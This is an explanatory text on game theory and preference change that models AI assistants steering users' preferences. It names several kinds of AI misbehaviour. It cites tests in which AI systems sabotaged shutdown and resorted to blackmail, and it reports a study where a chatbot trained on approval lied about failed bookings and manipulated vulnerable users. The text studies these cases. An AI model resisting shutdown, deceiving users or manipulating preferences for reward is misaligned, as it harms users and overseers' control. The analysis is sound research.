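In 1956, an electoral college of 300 members chose the president of Finland. The 56 Communist members wanted Urho Kekkonen to win, but in the first round 42 of them voted for the Socialist candidate, Karl-August Fagerholm, whom they disliked intensely. Their votes eliminated the conservative incumbent, Paasikivi, who would have beaten Kekkonen in the second round. All the Communists then voted for Kekkonen, who defeated Fagerholm by 151 votes to 149. The Communists wanted the same result throughout, though someone who saw only the first round might have concluded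 that their preference had changed.

The Socialists' best move in the electoral college was to withdraw Fagerholm, which could have stopped Kekkonen by leaving him to face Paasikivi. But they kept Fagerholm because withdrawing him was a bad move inside the party. Their leaders would have had to explain to party activists and voters why they were abandoning a successful candidate.

Tsebelis represents the other arena by letting the payoffs in the principal arena vary. We can see how this works in the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would get more if they both cooperated.

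Now suppose that another arena adds *b* to a player's payoff for cooperating. The players might be two parties in a coalition, each of which gains *b* from its own voters by appearing loyal. Each player then faces these payoffs:

| Player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + *b* | *b* |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If *b* is below 1, defecting is still better in both columns. If *b* is between 1 and 2, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, which makes the game *chicken*. It has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and a third in which each cooperates with probability *b* − 1. If *b* is above 2, cooperating is better in both columns, so both players cooperate.

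If only one player receives *b*, that player cooperates when *b* exceeds 1, because the other player is sure to defect. With *b* = 1.5, an observer of the principal arena sees the player accept 0 when defecting would have brought 1. The observer might attribute this to altruism or a change in preferences, but the player is receiving 1.5 outside that arena.

An earlier article by Tsebelis, *Nested Games* (1988), tests the theory on French electoral coalitions in 1978. The parties in a coalition play a game with each other, and the payoffs depend on the larger contest between the coalition and its opponents. The theory predicts how well partners will stick together, based on the relative sizes of the coalitions and of the parties within them, and the election results supported these predictions. Parties also behaved differently when voters could see their actions.

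A researcher who reads chatbot transcripts can easily make the observer's mistake. Suppose the user in the essay game has fixed utilities of 3 for keeping the goal and 0 for switching. At lunchtime, the user's employer moves a shift to the night before the essay is due. A finished draft would now save an evening, which is worth *b* to the user, so the user switches if *b* exceeds 3. The transcript shows a user who wanted lessons in the morning and a finished essay in the afternoon. If the assistant praised its own drafts in between, this steering will appear to have caused the change.

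The single-utility test gives the right answer here only if the complete histories include the shift change. Random assignment gives some protection, because shifts should change about as often in the neutral group as in the steered one. For a single user, we could check whether they go back to tutoring when the employer changes the shift again.

Tsebelis assumes that players are rational and well informed, and concludes that nested games are "the only explanation" for choices that seem suboptimal. This leaves out the possibility that a player's goals have changed. It also has the same problem as stable tastes, because a modeller can explain any choice by inventing another arena. A nested-game explanation therefore needs independent evidence that the other arena exists and matters. In the Finnish case, the second-round vote provides some, because the Communists backed Kekkonen as soon as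 doing so could make him president.

Tsebelis also counts games about the rules as nested games. In *institutional design*, a player changes the rules to gain a better option. The visible lock from the previous section is an example. Someone who studied only the conversation would not see why the assistant had stopped steering.

### Solving a two-level model

In a two-level model, the outer level determines what the players want in the inner game. We solve it in three steps:

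1. Solve the inner game for every combination of utility functions that the outer level could select.
2. Carry the results outward by valuing each solution according to the standard used at the outer level, such as revenue or number of offspring.
3. Solve the outer game, using those values as its payoffs.

The outer standard has to stay fixed while the inner utilities vary, because otherwise we would have no way to compare the solutions.

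*Strategic Choice of Preferences* (Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues, 2010) models people as, in effect, choosing their own preferences. Each player has a fixed underlying utility function and a menu of *personas*, objectives the player can adopt before the game starts. A persona is something like a mood or habit. People learn over a lifetime which ones serve them well, usually without thinking about it, and they can't drop one at will. The basic model assumes that players can see each other's personas.

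One of the paper's examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 6, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 4 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player can be selfish or "charitable", which means weighting both players' payoffs equally.

Step 1 is to solve the game for each pair of personas. Two selfish players defect. A selfish player also defects against a charitable one. The charitable player also defects, because mutual defection gives an average payoff of 4, while cooperating with a defector gives an average of 3. Two charitable players can cooperate, because this gives an average of 5, and either would reduce it to 3 by defecting.

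In step 2, we score these results using the players' underlying utilities. Each player gets 5 if both are charitable and 4 otherwise. In step 3, each player compares the two personas. Being charitable never lowers a player's payoff, and raises it by 1 if the other player is charitable too. Both being charitable is therefore an equilibrium, in which two people with purely selfish underlying interests cooperate in a game they play only once.

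This result isn't guaranteed, even with these payoffs. Two charitable players who expect each other to defect will both defect, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Both players being selfish is also an equilibrium.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, being charitable doesn't help. A charitable player now cooperates even with a defector, because this gives the two players an average of 2.5, while mutual defection gives only 1. A selfish player therefore defects and gets 5, leaving the charitable player with 0. Two charitable players get 3 each and two selfish players get 1 each. The outer game is therefore the original prisoner's dilemma, with "charitable" in place of "cooperate", and both players choose to be selfish.

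Wolpert and colleagues give the general condition. Let α be the payoff of a lone defector, β the payoff from mutual cooperation and γ the payoff from mutual defection, with 0 for a lone cooperator. If a charitable player gives weight *s* to their own payoff and 1 − *s* to the other player's, cooperation requires

1 − γ/α < *s* ≤ β/α.

In the 6, 5, 4, 0 game, any *s* between 1/3 and 5/6 works. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, *s* would have to be both above 0.8 and no more than 0.6, which is impossible.

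The model also shows how a penalty for defecting can destroy cooperation, an effect known as *crowding out*. Suppose the four payoffs are 20, 16, 11 and 0, and charitable players again weight both players' payoffs equally. When a charitable player faces a defector, the two players' payoffs average 10 if the charitable player cooperates and 11 if they defect, so they defect. A selfish player therefore can't exploit a charitable one, and both players can do well by being charitable, which gets them 16 each.

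With a fine of 3 for defecting, a lone defector gets 17 and two defectors get 8 each. Charitable players now cooperate even against a defector, because cooperating gives them an average of 8.5 and defecting gives them 8. A selfish player can then get 17 against a charitable one, more than the 16 from also being charitable, so both players become selfish and end up with 8 each. Anyone who changes the payoffs of the inner game therefore has to repeat all three steps, rather than only check that the new incentive favors the intended behavior.

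A two-level model's predictions also depend heavily on the menu of preferences that players can choose from. Wolpert and colleagues prove that if every player can choose to be indifferent between outcomes, any outcome can occur in equilibrium as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if everyone else tried to hurt them. This is because indifferent players are willing to do anything, including punishing someone who departs from the plan. A modeller therefore needs evidence about which preferences people can adopt.

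While a player has a persona, they rank outcomes differently and act on that ranking, so in one sense their preferences really do change. Their underlying utilities stay the same and determine whether the persona was a good choice. The steered user in the essay game differs mainly in that they didn't choose their new utilities, and their starting utilities no longer guide any choice.

### Evolution as the outer level

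In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed the *indirect evolutionary approach*, in which people act on preferences they did not choose. Their *material payoffs*, such as money or offspring, determine which preferences become more common. Steps 1 and 2 are the same as before. Step 3 is to find which mix of preferences would persist.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows that if people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the game played for material payoffs.

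The 5, 3, 1, 0 game illustrates both results. Suppose some people are *conditional cooperators*, who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. If preferences are visible, they can cooperate with each other and get 3 each, and defect against selfish people and get 1. Selfish people never get more than 1, so conditional cooperation spreads. If preferences are hidden, anyone who cooperates will sometimes meet a selfish person, who gets 5, so selfishness spreads.

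Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, add AI agents to a model of this kind. Each person picks an AI to act for them, and the other side can see which one. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one does whatever its user prefers. The moral AI lets a conditional cooperator prove that they will cooperate, but it also makes them easy to exploit.

The 5, 3, 1, 0 game illustrates the effect. Suppose conditional cooperators get an extra 3 units of utility from mutual cooperation, so it is worth 6 to them. Without AI, they cooperate only if they expect at least half of the people they meet to do so. If they make up only 40 per cent of the population, everyone defects and gets 1, so neither group grows at the other's expense.

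In one equilibrium with AI, 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators, or 28 per cent of the population, choose the moral AI. The moral AI gives a conditional cooperator 6 against the 40 per cent of people who are also conditional cooperators and 0 against the rest, which averages 2.4. The unconstrained AI gives 6 against the 28 per cent who use the moral AI and 1 against everyone else, which also averages 2.4. Conditional cooperators are therefore indifferent between the two. But their material payoff averages about 1.3, while that of selfish people averages 0.28 × 5 + 0.72 × 1 = 2.12. Selfish people therefore become more common and fewer people adopt the moral AI, until conditional cooperators make up only a sixth of the population and nobody uses the moral AI.

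Ao and Wu call this process "self-liquidating". It need not happen if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI, because that option allows an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the moral AI and both groups do equally well.

As Ao and Wu point out, the mix of preferences in the population changes in this model, but no individual's preferences do. The same can happen among a chatbot's users. If people who want to learn leave an essay assistant and people with deadlines stay, the average user will want finished drafts more than before, even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers need to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, before they attribute such a shift to the assistant.

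### Retraining and the AI player's own utilities

An AI system's preferences are easier to choose than a person's, because the developer can train them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a "preference selection game" in which people first choose the reward functions of their AI agents, and the agents then bargain. People have long gained an advantage by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and with AI they could choose almost any degree of stubbornness.

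Owners who choose their agents' preferences may all make them too tough. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide. Two moderate agents take 5 each, a tough agent takes 7 and leaves a moderate one 3, and two tough agents fail to agree and get nothing. Each owner receives what their agent wins, so the owners' choice of agent is a game of chicken. In the equilibrium where both owners randomise, each picks a tough agent 40 per cent of the time. Negotiations then fail 16 per cent of the time, and each owner gets 4.2 on average, compared with 5 if both chose moderate agents.

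Hadfield and Koh also consider AI agents whose preferences change during a game. People might reprogram an agent, or an agent might adopt new preferences because it expects them to serve its current ones better. In the terms of the previous section, each version of the agent is a separate self with its own utilities, and the modeller has to state what each version foresees. A version that expects retraining may try to prevent it if the retrained version would act in ways that the current version values less. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail. Those tests involved a threat of shutdown, so they are only indirect evidence about how a system would respond to retraining.

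*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how later training can undo earlier training. An agent repeatedly chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. Each time, the environment rewards one of the two actions. Copies of the agent that chose that action multiply, and the rest disappear. All the copies face the same conditions, so if they all choose the same action, they die out the first time the environment rewards the other. In the long run, the population grows fastest if its copies take each action as often as the environment rewards it.

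An agent can learn these frequencies by counting. Suppose people have rewarded conduct 80 times and the task 20 times, so the agent picks the task 20 per cent of the time. The developer then trains it in a sandbox that rewards only the task. After 20 rounds, the agent has seen 40 task rewards out of 120 and picks the task a third of the time. After 60 rounds, it picks the task half the time. With ten times as much initial experience of human rewards, it would have needed 600 rounds to reach half. As Brennan and colleagues point out, violations can therefore become common well before the agent's usual behaviour has changed. An agent that remembers only recent rounds is even more vulnerable.

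Their model describes how often an agent chooses each action, so a modeller still has to decide which utilities represent that behaviour. They tried similar training on small neural networks but do not claim that deployed language models learn the same way. The practical lesson for modelling an assistant is to recheck its payoffs after each round of training.

### The developer's choice of reward

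Several published models come close to a nested game for a conversational assistant. In such a game, a developer would choose the assistant's reward in an outer game while the user's utilities change in an inner one. Four searches of preprints in late 2026 found no model of this kind, though a wider search might. The models of Shirali, Zhu and colleagues and Pahuja and colleagues, discussed earlier, all keep the user's utilities fixed. Ao and Wu's AI acts for its user but doesn't try to change what the user wants. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning for language models, uses the word "nested", but for puzzles in which the result of one game can rule out a move in another.

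The following application of the method to the essay game is therefore original, and its numbers are invented. The developer moves first and picks one of two rewards for the assistant. If the developer rewards use, the assistant's payoffs stay as they have been so far. The other reward cuts the assistant's payoff for a switched goal from 5 to 2, before subtracting 0.5 for steering.

| Outcome | Assistant rewarded for use | Assistant with reduced reward for switching |
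|---|---|---|
| Consult, neutral, keep | 2 | 2 |
| Consult, neutral, switch | 5 | 2 |
| Consult, steer, keep | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Consult, steer, switch | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The middle column always gives the developer's own earnings, because changing what the assistant is trained to pursue doesn't change what users pay. Steering always works, as in the previous section. A share *q* of users is naive, and the rest are sophisticated and can see which reward the developer has chosen.

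We first solve the conversation for each reward. An assistant rewarded for use steers. Naive users consult it and switch goals, while sophisticated users stay away. An assistant with the reduced reward answers neutrally, because steering would lower its payoff from 2 to 1.5 whatever the user did next. Both kinds of user then consult it and keep their goals.

Given these results, the developer earns 4.5*q* per potential user by rewarding use and 2 by choosing the reduced reward. Rewarding use therefore earns more when *q* exceeds 4/9 (about 44 per cent). In this model, the developer's choice of reward sets the assistant's utilities before the conversation, and steering changes the user's utilities during it.

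The result depends on sophisticated users being able to see the reward, much as the evolution of cooperation depended on visible preferences. If they couldn't see it but consulted the assistant anyway, the developer could earn 4.5 from every user by rewarding use. Their trust would be misplaced, so they stay away. With only naive users left, the developer earns 4.5*q* by rewarding use and 2*q* otherwise, so it rewards use however small *q* is. If *q* is 0.1, it earns 0.45. It could have earned 2 by proving that its assistant had no reason to steer users, so it should welcome an independent audit of its training.

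A rival changes the outer game again. Suppose there are two developers, and naive users split evenly between them because they expect neutral answers from both. Sophisticated users also split evenly if both assistants are neutral, but they all go to the neutral one if only one steers. Each developer's earnings are then:

| Developer's assistant | Rival's assistant is neutral | Rival's assistant steers |
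|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 2 − *q* |
| Steers | 2.25*q* | 2.25*q* |

When *q* is below 4/9, both developers choose the neutral assistant. When it is above 8/13 (about 0.62), both choose the one that steers. Between these values, the game is like chicken, and if neither developer randomises, one steers and the other doesn't. If *q* is 0.5, the neutral developer earns 1.5 and the one that steers earns about 1.1. Competition gives sophisticated users an alternative, but it doesn't protect naive users.

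*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a more optimistic result about competing AI designers, who commit to rules of conversation before a user talks to their systems. If the user's utility function is a weighted average of the designers' own, then under certain conditions she does as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned system. The user in this model knows what she wants and needs the AI only for information. If the conversation can change what she wants, the weighted-average condition no longer specifies which of her utility functions the average has to match.

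We don't know what *q* is for any real assistant. An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows why rewarding use may be tempting. In it, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, and then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third it would have got from an even split. People who chose it often said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

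The 54.6 per cent isn't an estimate of *q*, because a person can enjoy flattery and still see what it might do to them. Researchers could estimate *q* with the app rankings described in the previous section, or by asking users to predict what they will want after talking to a steering assistant and comparing their predictions with their later choices.

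## Modelling an assistant that gains by changing its user's preferences

In the essay game so far, the assistant steers the user because its developer rewards it more when the user switches. An obvious remedy is to give the assistant no goal except satisfying the user. *Assistance games*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, take this approach. In these games, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, which scores each step by how good it is for the person. Only the person knows this function. The machine starts with probabilities over the possible functions and updates them as it observes the person's actions.

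An assistant of this kind receives the same payoffs as the learner it helps, so it may misjudge what the learner wants, but it has nothing to gain from steering the learner's preferences. If the learner gets 3 for keeping the goal and 0 for switching, so does the assistant.

However, the model assumes that the person's reward function never changes. If steering can change the user's payoffs from 3 for tutoring and 0 for finished drafts to 1 and 4, the instruction to satisfy the user could refer to either set of preferences. The assistant earns 3 by tutoring a learner and 4 by giving finished drafts to a user who has come to prefer them.

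### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of step-by-step decisions, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function. Their *dynamic reward MDP* (DR-MDP) adds a variable θ for the person's preference state:

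| Part | What it contains | In the essay game |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | States of the outside world | How far the conversation and the essay have got |
| Θ | Preference states the person can be in | Starting (3 for keeping, 0 for switching) or changed (1 and 4) |
| *A* | The AI's actions | Answer neutrally or steer |
| *T* | Probability of each next state and next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action | Steering changes θ with probability *p* |
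| *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ) | Reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching *s*′, as judged from θ | The user's utilities |

The last part lets us evaluate a step from any preference state, including one the person isn't in at the time. For example, a learner can say today how bad it would be to receive only finished drafts next month, even if they would be happy with the drafts by then.

The person isn't a player in this model. Anything they do is part of *T*, so they can't plan ahead or stay away.

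Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" because it covers anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, including beliefs and emotions. They think a change in beliefs alone generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that current methods of learning rewards from behaviour can separate the two. A modeller who estimates a change in θ therefore needs the tests described earlier to find out whether preferences have changed.

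The model also needs an objective for the AI. One possibility is *real-time reward*, which scores every step by the preference state the person is in when it happens:

*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁; θ₀) + *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂; θ₁) + … + *R*(*s*ₕ₋₁, *a*ₕ₋₁, *s*ₕ; θₕ₋₁),

where *h* is the *planning horizon*, the number of steps the AI takes into account. Carroll and colleagues compare this with seven other objectives, which matter mainly for judging outcomes. They also prove that, once we choose an objective, an ordinary MDP has the same best policies (rules for choosing actions), provided that its states record the whole history. The AI therefore has one fixed utility function over complete histories, even though the person doesn't.

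### Influence compared with doing nothing

A person's preferences may change without the AI, so we need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, under which the AI always does nothing, much as an experiment uses a group without AI. A policy *influences* the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths that θ can take, compared with inaction. Exogenous changes therefore don't count as influence.

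It is often unclear what "doing nothing" means. Even a neutral answer from a chatbot may change what the user wants. In their news feed example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for it influences the person, meaning that it moves θ off its natural path. The definition doesn't require intent, so it also covers preference changes that are side effects of pursuing something else. It doesn't imply harm either, since a good Spanish tutor also influences people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the DR-MDP, argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

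### When influence pays for itself

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob's natural state is not to believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer for the next step, or do nothing, which puts him in his natural state for the next step. In his natural state, Bob values conspiracy content at −100 and inaction at 10. As a believer, he values conspiracy content at 100 and inaction at −100.

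Under real-time reward, the first step of influence costs 100 and every later step earns 100. The totals are:

| Steps | Always show conspiracy content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Influence therefore gives the AI a net gain from the third step onward, and no mixture of the two actions does better. The AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist because this maximises the ratings Bob himself gives.

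This result depends on adding numbers from two reward functions. If we divide the believer's numbers by ten, his ranking stays the same, but influence never raises the AI's total. The first step still lowers the total by 100, and each later step now adds only the 10 that the AI could have had by doing nothing. We refused to average the user's 0 and 4 in the essay game for the same reason.

This matters less, however, for predicting what an AI will do. If a company trains a recommender system to maximise clicks, a believer's click counts the same as anyone else's. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning in effect maximise real-time reward, because they add up engagement as it happens. We can therefore use the sum to predict the system's behaviour even if it is a poor measure of Bob's welfare.

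In another of their examples, a person in one preference state rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Influence moves the person to a second state, where they rate inaction 25 and influence 20. The person prefers inaction in both states, yet an AI that maximises real-time reward chooses influence at every step except the last, because the person's higher ratings then give it 20 rather than 5.

*Theorem 1* in Carroll and colleagues generalises the argument. It applies to a finite DR-MDP with two preference states, θ₀ and θ₁, in which nothing happens by chance. The person starts in θ₀, the AI can move them to θ₁ by taking a particular action in a state it can reach, and the move is permanent. Let *r*(π, *s*, θ) be the average real-time reward per step in the long run if the AI follows policy π from state *s* and preference state θ. Let *s*₁ be the state just after the change. Suppose that some policy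 π satisfies

*r*(π, *s*₁, θ₁) − max *r*(π₀, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε > 0,

where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never causes the change. Then, for every sufficiently long planning horizon, there is an influence incentive.

If a person would give higher ratings on average after being changed, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change them. The proof works because the AI incurs the loss from changing the person only once, while the gain grows with every further step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the AI does nothing, but similar reasoning applies to him.

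A version of the essay game with repeated sessions does satisfy the theorem. Suppose a developer rewards the assistant only with the user's rating of each session. A learner rates a tutoring session 3 and a steering session 0, but after being steered rates sessions of finished drafts 4. Over *h* sessions, the assistant gets 3*h* by tutoring, or 4(*h* − 1) by steering in the first session and then writing drafts. The totals are equal at four sessions, and steering earns more from five onwards. An assistant rewarded only for user satisfaction can therefore have the same incentive to steer as one rewarded for revenue.

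The theorem gives no minimum length for the horizon and doesn't account for the possibility that the person leaves. If Bob had an even chance of quitting for good after the first conspiracy video, and the AI got nothing once he quit, influencing him would become worthwhile for the AI at the fourth step rather than the third.

### Why a short planning horizon is no cure

If influence pays only in the long run, a developer might train the AI to consider only the next step. Whether this works depends on the kind of influence, because a longer horizon can have three effects:

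1. It makes more kinds of influence possible. An AI can't learn a ten-step method of persuasion if its training covers only five steps.
2. It gives influence time to repay its initial cost, as in Bob's case.
3. It exposes costs that arrive late, which can make influence unattractive.

Clickbait is an example of the third effect. In the model of Carroll and colleagues, a misleading headline gets more engagement now but leaves the reader disillusioned. Suppose a trusting reader gives 2 units of engagement to ordinary news and 3 to clickbait, while a disillusioned reader gives 0 to anything on the next visit. A system that plans only for the current visit always shows a trusting reader clickbait. A system that always plans for the current visit and the next one starts with news, because news followed by clickbait would bring 5 units, while clickbait followed by anything would bring 3. On the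 next visit it again plans two visits at a time, so it chooses news again and never shows clickbait. If it knows that a visit is the reader's last, it chooses clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also allow the system to learn to make people addicted, which it could not have done with a shorter one. Influence can also stop being worthwhile for the system as the horizon grows. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, it is worthwhile for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones.

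It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. The system makes no explicit plan for later videos, but its predictions include what viewers watch next, and the site retrains its prediction model on the results of its latest choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as explicit long-term planning. A modeller should therefore set *h* according to the period the training measure covers, rather than the number of choices the system makes at a time.

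### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether such incentives produce manipulation in a language model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

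The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage those who rewarded encouragement. In the second, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. In the fourth, it learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme.

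The therapy and political conversations lasted only one exchange, so the model could hardly have been planning for the long term. These results therefore support the point that a short horizon isn't enough.

When only 2 per cent of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to target them and behave properly with the rest. The researchers had made these vulnerable users easier to identify by writing signs of gullibility or dependence into their descriptions, though real users may also reveal such traits over a long conversation.

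Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These findings show that training on approval can reward manipulation, but they don't show a change in users' preferences. The therapy users already wanted what the model encouraged. The travellers acquired a false belief, and the users who never heard about the dangers probably did too. Simulated users also can't show how real people's preferences would have responded.

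### A user who accepts some risk of steering

The DR-MDP describes the assistant's incentives well, but in the essay game the user can also choose not to use the assistant. If the assistant steers, a chance move changes the user's utilities with probability *p*, and the user switches goals. Otherwise the user keeps the original goal. We can solve this game for any *p*.

The assistant's calculation is the same as it would be if the user had fixed utilities and planned to switch at random. Steering gives the assistant 1.5 + 3*p* on average and a neutral answer gives it 2, so it steers if *p* exceeds 1/6.

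A sophisticated user who expects steering gets 3 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 with probability *p*, judged by the starting utilities. Consulting is then worth 3 − 3*p*, compared with 2 for working alone, so the user stays away if *p* exceeds 1/3. This gives three cases:

| Chance that steering works | What happens | User's payoff, starting utilities | Assistant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | User consults, assistant is neutral | 3 | 2 |
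| Between 1/6 and 1/3 | User consults, assistant steers | 3 − 3*p* | 1.5 + 3*p* |
| Above 1/3 | User works alone | 2 | 0 |

In the middle case, the user knows that the assistant will steer them and consults it anyway, because the tutoring is worth the risk. An observer shouldn't conclude from this that the user is naive or doesn't mind being steered.

The estimate of *p* from the invented experiment was 0.20, which falls in this range. At this value, the user's expected payoff is 2.4, 0.6 less than with a neutral assistant, while the assistant gains only 0.1 by steering. But the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.09 to 0.31, and at the lower end the assistant would stay neutral. The experiment is therefore precise enough to predict that a sophisticated user will consult the assistant, but not to predict whether the assistant will steer.

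Above 1/3, as when steering always works, the user and the assistant would both gain if the assistant could commit to neutrality. Between 1/6 and 1/3, only the user would gain. At 0.20, for example, the commitment would lower the assistant's payoff by 0.1, so its developer would have no reason to offer it unless users paid for it or a regulator required it.

The assistant's payoff rises from 2 to 2.5 as steering becomes more effective, with *p* going from 1/6 to 1/3. Beyond that point, sophisticated users leave and the payoff drops to zero. A developer whose users understand the game would therefore prefer an assistant that is only moderately good at steering.

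That protection weakens if users underestimate *p*. Suppose they think it is 0.2 but it is 0.6. They consult the assistant expecting 2.4 but get an average of 1.2, measured by their starting utilities, which is less than they would have got alone. They know that steering happens but not how well it works, so they fall between fully naive and fully sophisticated.

It also weakens if the assistant can tell users apart, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues could. Suppose steering works with probability 0.9 on a tenth of users and 0.01 on the rest, an average of about 0.10. An assistant that had to treat everyone alike would stay neutral. One that recognises the vulnerable tenth will steer them and get 4.2 from each. If users don't know which group they are in, their expected payoff from consulting is 2.73, so all of them consult. The vulnerable users get only 0.3 on average, and would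 have stayed away if they had known their group. A modeller should therefore estimate how *p* varies between users and how much of that variation the assistant can detect.

### How far ahead a user must plan to retrain an algorithm

In the essay game, the user can defend against the assistant only by avoiding it or locking the later choice. In other settings, a user may also be able to change what the assistant does. In Shirali's model of users with a rational and an impulsive system, users move first by settling on a pattern of behaviour, and the engagement-maximising algorithm responds to it.

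Suppose a therapy chatbot can offer comforting agreement or more demanding help. The demanding help is worth 10 to the user and the agreement is worth 8, but the user spends twice as long with the chatbot when it offers agreement. Most other users prefer agreement, so the chatbot offers it by default. The user can refuse it, which shows the chatbot what kind of user this is.

Refusing gives up 8 now in exchange for 2 more at every later step. It takes four later steps to recover the cost, so the user must care about more than five steps in total. Shirali's general condition is that the user's effective horizon must exceed

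*r*(*b*) / [*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)],

where *r*(*b*) is the reward from what the user really wants and *r*(*a*) the reward from the tempting alternative. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) if the user multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay. A horizon of five means that γ is 0.8. Users who plan less far ahead accept the agreement every time and lose 2 per step for as long as they stay. The closer the two options are in value, the further ahead a user has to plan, because each later step brings a smaller gain.

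This condition applies when the user's type is too rare to affect the algorithm's default. If enough users share the same interests, the algorithm may offer the better content without that sacrifice.

A signal that takes a little effort can make the user's task easier. Suppose the chatbot has a "not what I need" button, and pressing it takes effort that lowers the user's payoff by 1. Pressing it shows what the user wants, so the user no longer has to refuse the agreement. With these numbers, the user can press the button and still accept the agreement just under half the time, for a first-step payoff of about 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 0. The sacrifice falls from 8 to 5, and the critical horizon from 5 to 3.5 steps. The user must accept the agreement less than half the time because it holds their attention twice as long, and accepting it more often would make it the better option for the chatbot.

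The user wants the demanding help throughout, and only the algorithm's behaviour changes. The button therefore serves a different purpose from the lock in the essay game. If steering had already changed what the user wants, the later self would have no reason to press the button.

### Persuasion and attitudes to risk

Information can also change how cautious someone appears. Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion*, models a sender who designs signals to influence a receiver's attitude to risk. The paper applies the model to insurance rather than AI, but an assistant that gives financial or medical advice could be in the sender's position.

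The receiver judges a risk by its *average value-at-risk* at level α, which is the average of the worst outcomes that together have probability 1 − α. A higher α therefore means more caution. In Liu's example, α is 1/3, and the receiver thinks two states of the world are equally likely. The loss is 52 or 28 in one state and 60 or 0 in the other, with even chances in each.

Each of the four losses has a probability of 1/4. The worst two thirds of the probability therefore includes the full 1/4 for each of the losses of 60 and 52, and two thirds of the 1/4 for the loss of 28. The average loss, weighted by these probabilities, is 49.

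The receiver then learns the state and revises α to match the original calculation. In the second state, that calculation included only the worst half of the outcomes, the 60 and not the 0, so α rises to 1/2. In the first state, it included the worst five sixths, so α falls to 1/6. The revised risk is 42.4 in the first state and 60 in the second, or 51.2 on average.

The sender can change this average by sending signals before the receiver learns the state. Signals that almost reveal the state lower the average to about 45.5, because a receiver who is already nearly certain of the state hardly revises α on learning it. The sender can also raise the average to about 51.5 with signals that lead the receiver to give the first state a probability of 1/3 three quarters of the time, and to be almost certain of that state otherwise. Liu suggests that someone protecting a computer system might want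 users to perceive more risk, while an attacker might want them to perceive less.

The receiver's original rule and beliefs fully determine the new level of α, and the revision leaves the overall assessment of this gamble at 49. So far, new information can explain the change without a new preference, although a researcher who measured α before and after would report a change in risk preference.

The answer changes if the receiver has another decision to make after the revision. Suppose that in the second state the receiver can pay 50 to avoid the gamble between 60 and 0. At the start, under the original rule, a plan to pay has a risk of 50.75 and a plan to gamble has a risk of 49, so the receiver plans to gamble. After learning the state, the receiver uses the revised level, rates the gamble at 60, and pays. The receiver now ranks the same two options in the opposite order, which is a changed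 preference by the standard used for the essay user.

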